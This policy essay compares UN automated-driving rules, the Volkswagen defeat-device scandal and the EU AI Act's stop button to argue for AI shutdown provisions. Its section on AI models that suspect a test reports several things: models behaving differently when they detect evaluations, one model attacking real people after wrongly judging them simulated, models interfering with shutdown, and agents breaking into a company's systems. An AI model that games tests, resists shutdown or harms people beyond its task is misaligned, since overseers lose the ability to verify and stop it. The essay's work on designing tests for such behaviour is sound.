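The rules on steering, lane keeping and emergency braking were written for vehicles with somebody in the driver's seat. On 24 June 2026 the UN vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted two texts on *automated driving systems*, which do all the driving themselves, in some cases with nobody aboard. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under the 1958 Agreement, whose parties grant type approvals and recognize each other's. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under the 1998 Agreement, which leaves certification to each country.

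Twelve parties, including the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Russia, voted for the global regulation and three abstained, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Regulation 185 applies to cars, vans, lorries, buses and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

Carmakers commented on a draft from January 2026. The last changes before the vote mostly concerned numbering and cross-references, though a few affected fallback and data recording, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The draft is therefore a good but imperfect guide to the adopted wording.

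### Taking back control

The rules sort driving features by whether they need a *fallback user*, a person who must take over when the system issues a transition demand. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, ADSF-1 features need one and ADSF-2 features do not. The draft required the system to keep checking that the fallback user was "awake" and "correctly seated" (paragraph 4.2.2.1.6 of the global regulation). If that person ignores a transition demand, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state.

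Override matters much less here than in the older rules, because some of the vehicles covered have no wheel or pedals for a passenger to override with. The forum also amended roughly 90 existing regulations so that they still apply to automated vehicles, including those without traditional driver controls, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

Even where a vehicle has controls, they may not work while the system is driving. The drafts required safeguards against misuse, and *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post by Covington lawyers on Inside Global Tech, gives disabling the manual controls as an example. Disabling the steering wheel would block every steering input, which goes further than Regulation 157, under which a car may ignore a weak turn of the wheel or suppress a dangerous one.

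A person who wants to drive then has to request *deactivation*. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, a diagram proposed for the official guidance separates deactivation from switching the system off. After deactivation, no feature is driving, but the system can stay on standby and check, for instance, whether it could drive on the current road.

It is unsettled whether the system must grant a user's request to deactivate it. In September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the safety group ETSC warned that readers could interpret the adopted wording as requiring a system to start deactivating whenever the user asks. Under their proposals, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a feature that needs no fallback user would start the procedure only if it assessed the user as available to drive. The system would give up control gradually, and could take some back if the vehicle began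 to respond unsafely. If the user was not "suitably engaged" when the time for the handover ran out, the system would end the handover and bring the vehicle to a safe state. It could instead keep driving if the user had requested the handover, but it would have to tell the user why.

These conditions are sensible for a passenger who has just woken up and wants to drive. But deactivation here means handing over to a human driver, so it does not help a passenger who cannot drive and only wants the car to stop. Drafters of an AI agreement should treat a request to take over separately from a request to stop. If people had to show that they could take over an AI agent's work before shutting it down, they could not shut down an agent whose work they were unable to do.

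The same group noted that the adopted text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. It proposed that the vehicle stop providing films and other entertainment at that point, as Regulation 157 already requires, and asked for new provisions on escalating warnings. In these respects the 2026 rules appear less specific than the lane-keeping rules of 2021.

### Police officers and remote staff

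An automated vehicle must also respond to police officers and others who direct traffic, whom the rules call *road safety agents*. According to draft UK guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the system needs strategies to detect and respond to their instructions, such as to pull over, give way or avoid a particular road. The instructions may come through lights, sirens, audio messages or written signs.

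The system does not have to obey the officer by itself. A feature may hand control to its fallback user, if it has one. The manufacturer may also rely on remote staff or let the officer get in and drive. A later proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would confirm that deactivating the system is an appropriate response if doing so makes one of these alternatives possible.

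After a collision, the draft required the vehicle to stop and remain stationary "unless directed by a road safety agent" (paragraph 4.1.3.2). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that this seemed to assume an officer would arrive quickly. On a remote road, a damaged vehicle could block a lane for a long time. A treaty that lets only officials restart a stopped AI system would have the same problem when no official can be reached, for example at weekends.

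The rules are vaguer about people who intervene from a distance. The text of Regulation 185 mentions "remote" activities 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. In October 2026 the UK proposed sorting the terms into four groups:

- Remote termination: disabling the system's features until somebody lifts the order.
- Remote fleet management: observing vehicles without driving them.
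- Remote assistance: giving the system information while it continues to drive.
- Remote driving: a person elsewhere does the driving.

Remote termination is the closest equivalent to an AI shutdown order, because the features stay off until somebody deliberately lifts the order. Remote assistance leaves the system in control of the vehicle. The adopted text also uses "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", and the working group at first noted in its draft guidance that it had not agreed on definitions. According to a later proposal, the two phrases were not meant to differ, and the system continues to do all the driving in both cases. A reader could easily have taken "intervention" to mean that a person takes over.

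The UK also suggested possible new requirements for what a vehicle should do when expected remote support does not arrive. This could matter a great deal for a robotaxi company, since one network failure could cut many vehicles off from that support at once.

### Stopping with nobody aboard

The UN texts call the safe state a *mitigated risk condition*. According to a proposal for the guidance, they set out when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how, or exactly what the condition is. Under the proposal, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. Canada later suggested listing possible resting positions, such as in a lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space.

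Those positions differ greatly in safety. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) clarifies that when a vehicle leaves the conditions it can handle, it must aim to stop in a safe place and comply with traffic rules, whether or not it has a fallback user. An earlier draft suggested that vehicles without a fallback user could meet a lower standard, which would have been odd, since they have nobody to move them afterwards. In April 2026 experts recommended removing another explanation of how vehicles with and without a fallback user differ, because the group had not fully explored the question.

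In July the group also postponed dealing with cases where a vehicle stops successfully but somebody then crashes into it because of where it stopped. For now, manufacturers have considerable freedom to choose where a vehicle stops and to defend that choice in their safety documents. Regulation 157 is more prescriptive about how a car must stop.

China has set more detailed requirements nationally. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its mandatory standard GB 44721, published on 30 July 2026, requires a system to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre if the fallback user fails to take over, and to be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. The standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

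### Evidence in place of an override

Regulation 79 allows a driver to correct the steering and includes a test of whether the driver can. Approval of a vehicle with no driver has to be based on other evidence. In March 2026 Japan's representative told WP.29 that the new rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass and fail criteria.

A *safety management system* is the set of processes a manufacturer uses to find and control risks throughout the life of its product. A *safety case* is a structured argument that the product is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its vehicle yields to pedestrians at crossings, argue that its cameras detect them early enough, and support this with test results from day and night driving.

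The table shows how the work is divided, with paragraph numbers from the draft global regulation.

| Evidence | What the manufacturer supplies | What the authority or assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Processes for managing risk over the system's life | Audits them (6.1) |
| Simulation, track and road tests | Results, and evidence that the test tools are credible | Assesses the test environments (6.2) |
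| Safety case | Claims, arguments and supporting evidence | Reviews it (6.3) and may run its own tests (6.3.3) |
| In-service monitoring | Reports on incidents and performance | Checks how the vehicles behave after approval |

The manufacturer therefore does most of the testing, and the authority mostly judges documents. The draft global regulation left the authority's own tests "at the option of the Contracting Party" and, according to the Alliance, did not define precisely which scenarios they should cover. One authority could approve a vehicle after weeks of track tests, while another could approve a similar vehicle after only reading the manufacturer's documents.

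The safety standard is also hard to measure. The system must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" (paragraph 3.1). The Alliance objected that nobody had defined that driver's performance or how to demonstrate equivalence. Under proposed guidance, the phrase is a general concept, and manufacturers would explain how they apply it, with no approach presumed better than another. This leaves room for better methods as research improves, but it also lets two manufacturers compare their systems with different hypothetical drivers and both pass.

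Paragraph 4.1.2.1 of the draft also stated that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance called this unachievable, because sensors get blocked and stopping takes distance, and wanted a duty to avoid unreasonable risk instead. It has a commercial interest in a softer duty, but the problem is real, because no finite set of tests can prove that a system will never cause a crash. For the same reason, tests cannot verify a promise that an AI system will always obey a shutdown order.

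The draft also required an independent review of the safety case (5.3.4). According to the Alliance, it did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company, what qualifications they needed, or who would be liable for a mistaken approval. The Alliance preferred to allow internal reviewers who were organisationally separate from the developers. An internal reviewer may understand the system better, but foreign authorities have less reason to trust someone employed by the manufacturer.

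It is also not always clear what an assessor has to check. In September 2026 the UK compared the requirements in Regulation 185 with the provisions for assessing them, and found that some requirements had no specific assessment provision and some assessment provisions had no corresponding requirement. This would be a serious drafting fault in a shutdown clause, because a duty to stop on command could be binding while no laboratory had instructions to test it.

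The Alliance claimed that no country could yet assess safety cases in the depth the draft proposed. This is hard to verify, and the group was arguing against compulsory review before sale. But the Dutch authority spent more than eighteen months on Tesla's system, which a human supervises at all times, so any authority may be able to review only a few fully automated systems a year.

### Records and reports after approval

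Every vehicle must carry a data recorder. Under proposed guidance, investigators can retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard. If a vehicle has manual controls, its screen must also show when features were activated and deactivated, though data-protection rules may restrict access to the exact times. A driver accused of causing a crash could then see this record without depending on the manufacturer's software.

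Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in use and report significant safety events. The reports are less useful if the threshold for reporting is too low or too high. The Alliance complained that a draft injury threshold based on "medical attention" could cover somebody who gets a bandage at a pharmacy. It also argued that a towing threshold would include minor collisions, because slight damage to a sensor can leave an automated vehicle unable to drive. If the threshold is too high, an authority might learn of a weakness only after somebody has died.

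Near misses may give earlier warning. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research covering 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The drivers were people, so the measure may work less well for automated vehicles, which can make different mistakes.

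### One set of requirements, two kinds of certificate

The paragraphs on users are 4.2 in the global regulation and 6.2 in Regulation 185. A type-approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation 185, but a designated assessor may do so under the global regulation, depending on the country. The drafters had to adjust the wording to suit both, and in May 2026 they proposed replacing "approval authority" with "assessment" in one paragraph of the global text (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

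This did not remove the legal conflict. American vehicle safety standards must be objective and concern vehicle performance. The Alliance believed this ruled out a duty to write a safety case. It suggested putting that duty in a separate kind of regulation, under which the government would audit the documents but not approve them before sale. It still supported adopting the global regulation.

The United States voted in favour, but it may still decline to adopt the text under the 1998 Agreement, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) makes clear. On 31 July the agency asked for comments on an update to its voluntary guidance, with a deadline a year later. The American government has not yet made any of the shared requirements compulsory at home.

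Under Regulation 185, by contrast, mutual recognition applies. In January, Switzerland asked whether the rules on authorities' competence would also apply to countries that receive approvals. The United Kingdom answered that they apply only to authorities that grant them. A receiving country may therefore have to accept a safety case that its own officials lack the expertise to judge. Repeating a test can fairly easily settle doubts about a 50-newton steering limit, but not doubts about an auditor's view of a company's processes.

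Recognition also becomes harder when approval depends on several certificates. In September industry groups opposed a plan to require the authority that approves a manufacturer's vehicles to also certify its management systems, such as the one for cyber security. They said manufacturers would need two or three approvals of the same management system. The argument for the plan is presumably that an authority should examine the processes on which its approval depends.

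The UK and its approval agency have also raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle. A supplier could then undergo one audit and sell the system to several carmakers. But the supplier might withhold information from them, the requirements would be hard to divide, and legal responsibility could become unclear. Regulators would face the same problems if they certified an AI model's shutdown mechanism once and relied on that certificate for every product built on the model, because a customer's software might restart what the developer had stopped.

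### What the negotiators left for later

By May 2026, the negotiators' list of further work on the rules included deactivation, transitions from automated driving to driver assistance, remote assistance, safety cases and the provisions on mutual recognition. The transition to driver assistance could leave a person who asks an automated system to stop driving with one that still steers but now requires constant supervision.

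Some systems also use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions. Japan told the group in October that such *end-to-end* systems make it hard to see how the system reached a decision, reproduce that decision or find the cause of an accident. It proposed identifying the problems before amending the rules. The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI in vehicles through an audited management system, partly to avoid re-approving each model update. But an update could affect how a system responds to a stop command, so at least that behaviour should be tested again.

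A guidance and interpretation document is meant to help authorities apply both regulations in the same way without adding obligations. Negotiators dealt with nearly 60 requested changes at a meeting in Brussels in July, and GRVA, the working party on automated vehicles, sent a revised version to WP.29's session of 16–20 November. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date. Some governments had wanted to finish sooner, but others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

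Regulation 185 will probably take effect first. The UN notified the parties of the text on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), so the six-month objection period ends in late January 2027. At least 13 of the 62 parties would have to object to block the text. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gave January 2027, whereas UN News had expected the regulation to take effect within about a month of the vote. The global regulation entered the UN's registry on the day of the vote, but each country still has to adopt it.

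Authorities could therefore start granting approvals about two months before they have agreed guidance on what the requirements mean. Canada, France and Japan are leading workshops on implementation, which began on 15 October and can run until November 2028. A new working group will hold its first session in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026 and must deliver its proposed amendments by January 2029.

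## Diesel defeat devices and the problem of products that recognise the test

Type approval relies on a product behaving in use as it did in the test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with a *defeat device*, a design feature that makes a product behave differently in use than in the official test. Certifying an AI shutdown mechanism could run into a related problem, because some AI models also recognise tests.

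### Clean in the laboratory

In an emissions test, the car's wheels turn on a set of rollers, called a chassis dynamometer, while the car stays in place. The driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The fixed schedule lets authorities compare cars, but it also makes the test easy to recognise. Nobody steers during the twenty minutes on the rollers, which is another sign of a test. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed the inputs Volkswagen's software used to recognise the test in its notice of violation to the company: the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running.

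When the inputs matched a test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

Self-certification was not to blame, because government agencies had approved the cars in both the United States and Europe. Carmakers self-certify vehicle safety in the United States, but every car sold there also needs an emissions certificate from the EPA, as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. In Europe, one approval opened the whole EU market, so the software reached about 8.5 million cars there.

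The number of US cars known to have defeat devices grew as the investigation went on. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to nearly half a million, according to Yacobucci (2015) of the Congressional Research Service. In November the EPA accused the company of also using the devices in larger engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit. Volkswagen officials then told the agency that all its 3.0-litre diesel models sold in the US since 2009 had one. The final US figure was about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016. Worldwide, 11 million cars were affected, and Volkswagen has paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

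### The road tests that exposed it

The discovery cost very little by comparison. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted road measurements of European diesels sold in the United States. Engineers at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). In slides from 2019, their research centre, CAFEE, credited serendipity with "a major role".

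Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) tested three diesel cars with a portable emissions measurement system, which analyses a car's exhaust as it drives. The routes covered driving conditions typical of California's large population centres. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that one car also made a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on motorways between California and Washington State, and that two of the three had a conventional test in CARB's laboratory.

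Two of the cars were Volkswagens that had met the NOx standard of 0.07 grams per mile in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times as much as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much (WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). The worst result was about 2.5 grams per mile. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the standard on most routes, which made it hard to blame the measuring equipment or to argue that no diesel could meet the limit in real traffic.

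These results showed a gap between laboratory and road emissions, but not its cause. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a software update that CARB then found had made little difference. According to the EPA's notice, the company admitted to the defeat device only after the EPA and CARB made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. A shutdown agreement could similarly let an authority withhold the next certificate while a discrepancy remains unexplained. This would help because proving how a system works inside may take years, and the developer usually has most of the evidence.

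European regulators had reason to distrust laboratory emissions tests before the scandal. In October 2014 ICCT (2014) published measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and more than 140 hours of driving. Nearly all the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to a European Commission working group that was already preparing to add road tests to type approval. But Europe still had no binding limit on road emissions when the scandal broke.

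### An exception for protecting the engine

Defeat devices had been illegal in the EU for years. Regulation 715/2007 defines one as a design element that senses conditions such as temperature, speed or engine revolutions to change how the emission controls work, and that makes them less effective in normal use. Article 5(2) bans such devices, with three exceptions. The important one allows a device needed to protect the engine against damage or accident and to operate the vehicle safely.

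Some exception for protecting the engine is reasonable. Many diesels reduce NOx by feeding part of the exhaust back into the engine, and in certain conditions this can leave deposits or damage parts. But engineers can describe almost any reduction in emission control as good for the engine. Manufacturers decided for themselves what protection the engine needed, and approval authorities often had no detailed description of the software that they could use to challenge those decisions.

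The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the exception in a series of rulings:

- In December 2020 (case C-693/18) it decided that the exception covers only immediate risks of damage that create a specific hazard while somebody is driving. Clogging and ageing of the engine do not count, because they are a normal result of use.
- In July 2022 (C-128/20, C-134/20 and C-145/20) it ruled on Volkswagen software that ran exhaust recirculation at full effect only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. A device that has to operate for most of the year under normal driving conditions cannot rely on the exception. Nor can one for which another technical solution existed when the authority approved the car.
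- In November 2022 (C-873/19) it decided that environmental associations must be able to challenge a type approval in court.
- In March 2023 (C-100/21) it held that the rules also protect individual buyers, who must have a way to obtain compensation.

The 2022 rulings are awkward for the authorities because Germany's approval authority, the KBA, had accepted the temperature-dependent software as part of an update meant to repair the cars. The KBA had just dealt with one defeat device, yet it approved software that would fail the court's test in much of Europe, where the air is colder than 15 °C for a good part of the year.

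The court's reasoning would suit an AI shutdown clause. It pointed out that an exception carmakers could use for most of the year would apply more often than the ban. Drafters who let an AI system delay a shutdown "to prevent damage" could adopt the court's limits from the start: the danger must be immediate, there must be no other technical solution, and the exception must not apply in ordinary operation. The court set the first limit thirteen years after Europe passed the law and the other two after fifteen, when the cars were already on the road.

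Courts in different countries may also come to interpret the same words differently. British courts do not have to follow EU rulings made after 2020, although Britain kept the EU's emissions rules. In July 2026, after a trial about 20 sample cars, the High Court in London rejected most of the claims that Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan had used illegal defeat devices. Teknisk Ukeblad reported that the ruling would also bind about 800,000 similar claims against other makers. The court has yet to consider compensation for the limited breaches it found, according to Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial*, and the owners' lawyers plan to seek permission to appeal (Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). Many more courts would apply the exceptions in a global AI treaty, so the treaty would need either much tighter wording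 or a shared body to interpret them.

### How regulators repaired the system

The EU made the road test binding for new types of car in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. The car drives for 90 to 120 minutes in towns, on rural roads and on motorways while portable equipment measures its emissions. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, but on the road a car could at first emit 2.1 times as much, or 168 milligrams. From 2020 the allowance for new types fell to 1.43 times the limit.

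Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued over the allowance because it weakened the limit that legislators had set. The EU's General Court agreed with them in 2018. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case, and it did not rule on whether the allowance was lawful.

The road test seems to have worked fairly well on new cars. The TRUE Initiative, which measures exhaust from passing traffic, has found much lower NOx from diesels approved under the binding road test than from earlier ones. Some of the improvement may come from technology that makers would have fitted anyway. The test also has limits, including ranges of temperature and altitude, and software could in principle recognise those too. Older cars were a harder problem. The ICCT estimated in 2023 that about 13 million diesels with suspiciously high emissions were still on the road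 in the EU and Britain.

A 2016 EU regulation dealt with secrecy by requiring makers to tell the approval authority about any strategy that changes the emission controls in particular conditions, and to justify it. Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, then gave more people the power to check cars after approval:

| Who checks | What the law provides |
|---|---|
| National market surveillance authorities | Must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered in their country the year before, and no fewer than five |
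| European Commission | May test vehicles itself, order recalls across the EU and impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle |

A country that registers 2.8 million vehicles a year, about as many as Germany, must therefore test 70 of them, and at least a fifth of those tests must cover emissions. Such a small sample will catch a fault only if the authority picks the right models. The Commission's powers are probably the more important change, because a national authority may be reluctant to admit that it approved a faulty car or to punish a large domestic employer. Separate rules also let accredited independent laboratories test cars in use, roughly as the West Virginia engineers did without any official role.

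The United States kept its laboratory test and added tests that manufacturers could not predict. A week after the scandal broke, the EPA told manufacturers that it would also screen for defeat devices, and an official told reporters that the agency would not reveal what the extra tests were. An unpredictable test is harder to cheat but also harder for another country to repeat, so an approval that other countries must recognise probably needs both a published test and an unpublished one.

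Finding the fault was also quicker than fixing the cars. EPA approved the first modification in January 2017, rejected the one proposed for Passats with manual gearboxes that September, and was still approving others in July 2018. Most of the cars stayed on the road in the meantime. The 1958 Agreement's three-month limit for correcting a faulty product would have been far too short for them.

### AI models that suspect a test

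AI developers test how a model behaves in situations they could not safely create for real, such as a chance to deceive its operator. Researchers call a model's recognition that a situation is a test *evaluation awareness*. Developers can see signs of it in the model's written reasoning and in measurements of its internal activity.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models before release. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure. The technical paper behind the post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes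 that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

The 96 per cent figure counts how often the model considered that it might be in a test, which is weaker than being convinced of it, and it covers only cases that were tests. A model that considered this just as often during ordinary work could not reliably tell tests from ordinary work. Volkswagen's software worked because it could tell a test from ordinary driving. To judge whether a model can do the same, an authority would also need the figure for ordinary use.

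The suspicion may also change what the model does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of transcripts from automated audits, internal measurements linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic said little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

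A small experiment in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) comes closer to comparing the laboratory with the road. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but stricter safeguards, took a tempting shortcut in 34 per cent of runs of a task. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the only change was an added sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice tried only one change to the prompt, the most telling one from an earlier post, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

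*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of tests more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic had earlier declined to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model often remarked that they looked like tests and the company did not trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). If a model appears to recognise a shutdown test, a certifier could likewise record no result instead of a pass.

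AI models can also mistake real life for a test. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when the situation was rerun in simulation, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Mistaking a road for a test would only have made a Volkswagen run cleaner, but an AI model that mistakes real life for a test may do more harm, because it may conclude that nobody will get hurt.

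Defeat devices are relevant to shutdown requirements because some AI models have interfered with shutdown in experiments, as Palisade Research reported in 2025. If a model shut down on command only when it detected signs of a test, it would pass certification but keep running when somebody needed to stop it.

### Where the comparison fails

Volkswagen meant to deceive, as people had designed two modes of operation for its diesel cars and hidden one of them. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts in the United States and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

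The AI results can be explained without an intent to deceive. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic found no sign that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, was trying to fool its evaluators. The company suspected that recognising a test might make the model's ethical principles more prominent in its reasoning, but it could not rule out that recognising tests partly accounted for the model's low rates of deception in them. As the developer, Anthropic has an interest in a harmless explanation, but this one is plausible, since people also drive more carefully when they see a police car, usually without trying to deceive the police.

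The difference matters for enforcement because investigators could look for Volkswagen's software, and the company could rewrite it. Evaluation awareness emerges from training, so there may be no separate piece of code to find or remove. Fines can deter a company from cheating, but they don't give it a way to remove a tendency if it doesn't know how. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

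A treaty that banned only deliberate deception would therefore miss most of the problem. The EU's definition of a defeat device is a better model, because it depends on what the device does in normal use and does not require proof of intent to cheat. An AI clause could deny certification to any system that responds less reliably to a stop order in use than in the test, whatever the reason. Deliberate cheating, such as training a model to recognise the official shutdown test, could be a separate and more serious offence.

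Inspectors would still need an equivalent of the road test. They could run the same shutdown test with and without cues that it is a test, and compare the results. The worked clause must specify how many trials that takes. Inspectors could also order unannounced shutdowns of systems in ordinary use. In-service monitoring, which the UN's 2026 rules require for automated vehicles, could supply records of real stops.

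Whether a model recognises a shutdown test matters less if the operator cuts off power or network access from outside, because the stop then doesn't depend on the model's cooperation at that moment. Such a stop is also easier to test honestly, since a power switch works the same way whether or not the model suspects a test. But inspectors should choose the time of the test, because an unannounced shutdown interrupts paying customers and developers will want to schedule it for a quiet hour on a system with little to do.

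## The stop button in the EU AI Act, and what the Council of Europe treaty leaves out

A law has to require AI systems to obey stop orders before an inspector can test whether they do. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes close to requiring this in Article 14, which mentions a "stop" button. But Article 14 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

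### Article 14, clause by clause

The Act splits its duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it at work. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text in five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight "shall aim to" prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse. UN Regulation No. 171 also uses "aim" for results that a car may not always achieve.

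Paragraph 3 lets the provider build oversight into the system, "when technically feasible", or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The provider of the ranking software might add a control to the screen, or might only write in the manual that a manager should review every rejection.

Paragraph 4 contains the stop button. The deployer assigns oversight to particular people, and the system must reach the deployer in a form that enables them to:

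- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output (*automation bias*);
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

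Paragraph 5 adds the only numerical requirement in Article 14. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police and border authorities are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Overriding an output, unlike overriding a car's steering, depends on a delay before the output takes effect. A recruiter can override hiring software by interviewing a candidate it rejected, because some time passes between the ranking and the rejection letter. An AI agent that makes payments leaves no such gap, so whether anyone can "reverse" a payment depends on the bank.

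The stop clause is better drafted than many because it requires a safe state as well as a halt, which is closer to a factory's controlled stop than to unplugging the machine. But the article doesn't define a safe state for any kind of system, set a time limit, require the system to stay off, or specify which copies must stop. If one employer halts the ranking software, the provider can keep running it for every other customer. In the terms used for vehicles, the clause requires something like deactivation, and only arguably shutdown.

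The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify all five abilities. A provider could reasonably argue that software that ranks job applicants needs no stop button because the recruiter can close the window. The same argument would be alarming from the provider of a system that controls a city's water supply, but the Act mostly lets providers decide for themselves, before sale, whether their arguments are sound.

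### Which systems, and from when

High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is systems with uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and essential services. The second is AI built into products that EU safety rules already cover, such as lifts, toys and medical devices.

Article 14 was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force and postponed Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the law blog Data Protection Report (2026), the delay gives the committee that writes the technical standards time to publish them.

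Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* discusses a grace period under which the high-risk rules generally apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new date. A provider that starts selling ranking software in November 2027 could therefore leave out the stop button and keep selling the same design after that date.

The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the full high-risk regime. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the EU's machinery rules, and they should apply there by 2 August 2028. A similar arrangement already covered cars. Article 14 therefore has no direct effect on factory robots or cars, the products with the most detailed rules on stopping. This is sensible, since a general clause would add little to a rule as specific as a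 50-newton limit, but it means Article 14 will mostly govern software for which nobody has yet written a stopping test.

### Who checks the button

A provider must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The table lists the ways to do this under the original text of the European Commission's *Article 43*, parts of which the Omnibus has since amended.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
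|---|---|
| Biometrics | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Other Annex III uses, such as hiring, education and migration | The provider |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires |

A *notified body* is an organisation that an EU country has designated to carry out assessments, much like a technical service in vehicle approval. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documents, then continues to monitor the quality management system. In the self-assessment procedure, the provider checks the same kinds of material itself.

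Providers of most Annex III systems certify their own compliance, which the EU does not allow for the steering of a car. The provider of hiring software decides what an appropriate stop button is, checks that the software has one and signs the declaration of conformity. National authorities can investigate later. The Commission may require notified bodies to assess these systems if self-assessment protects people poorly, but it has to consider whether those bodies have enough capacity.

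A substantial modification requires a new assessment, except when a system continues to learn after sale and the provider planned and documented the changes at the first assessment. A shutdown rule should not extend this exception to changes to the stop itself.

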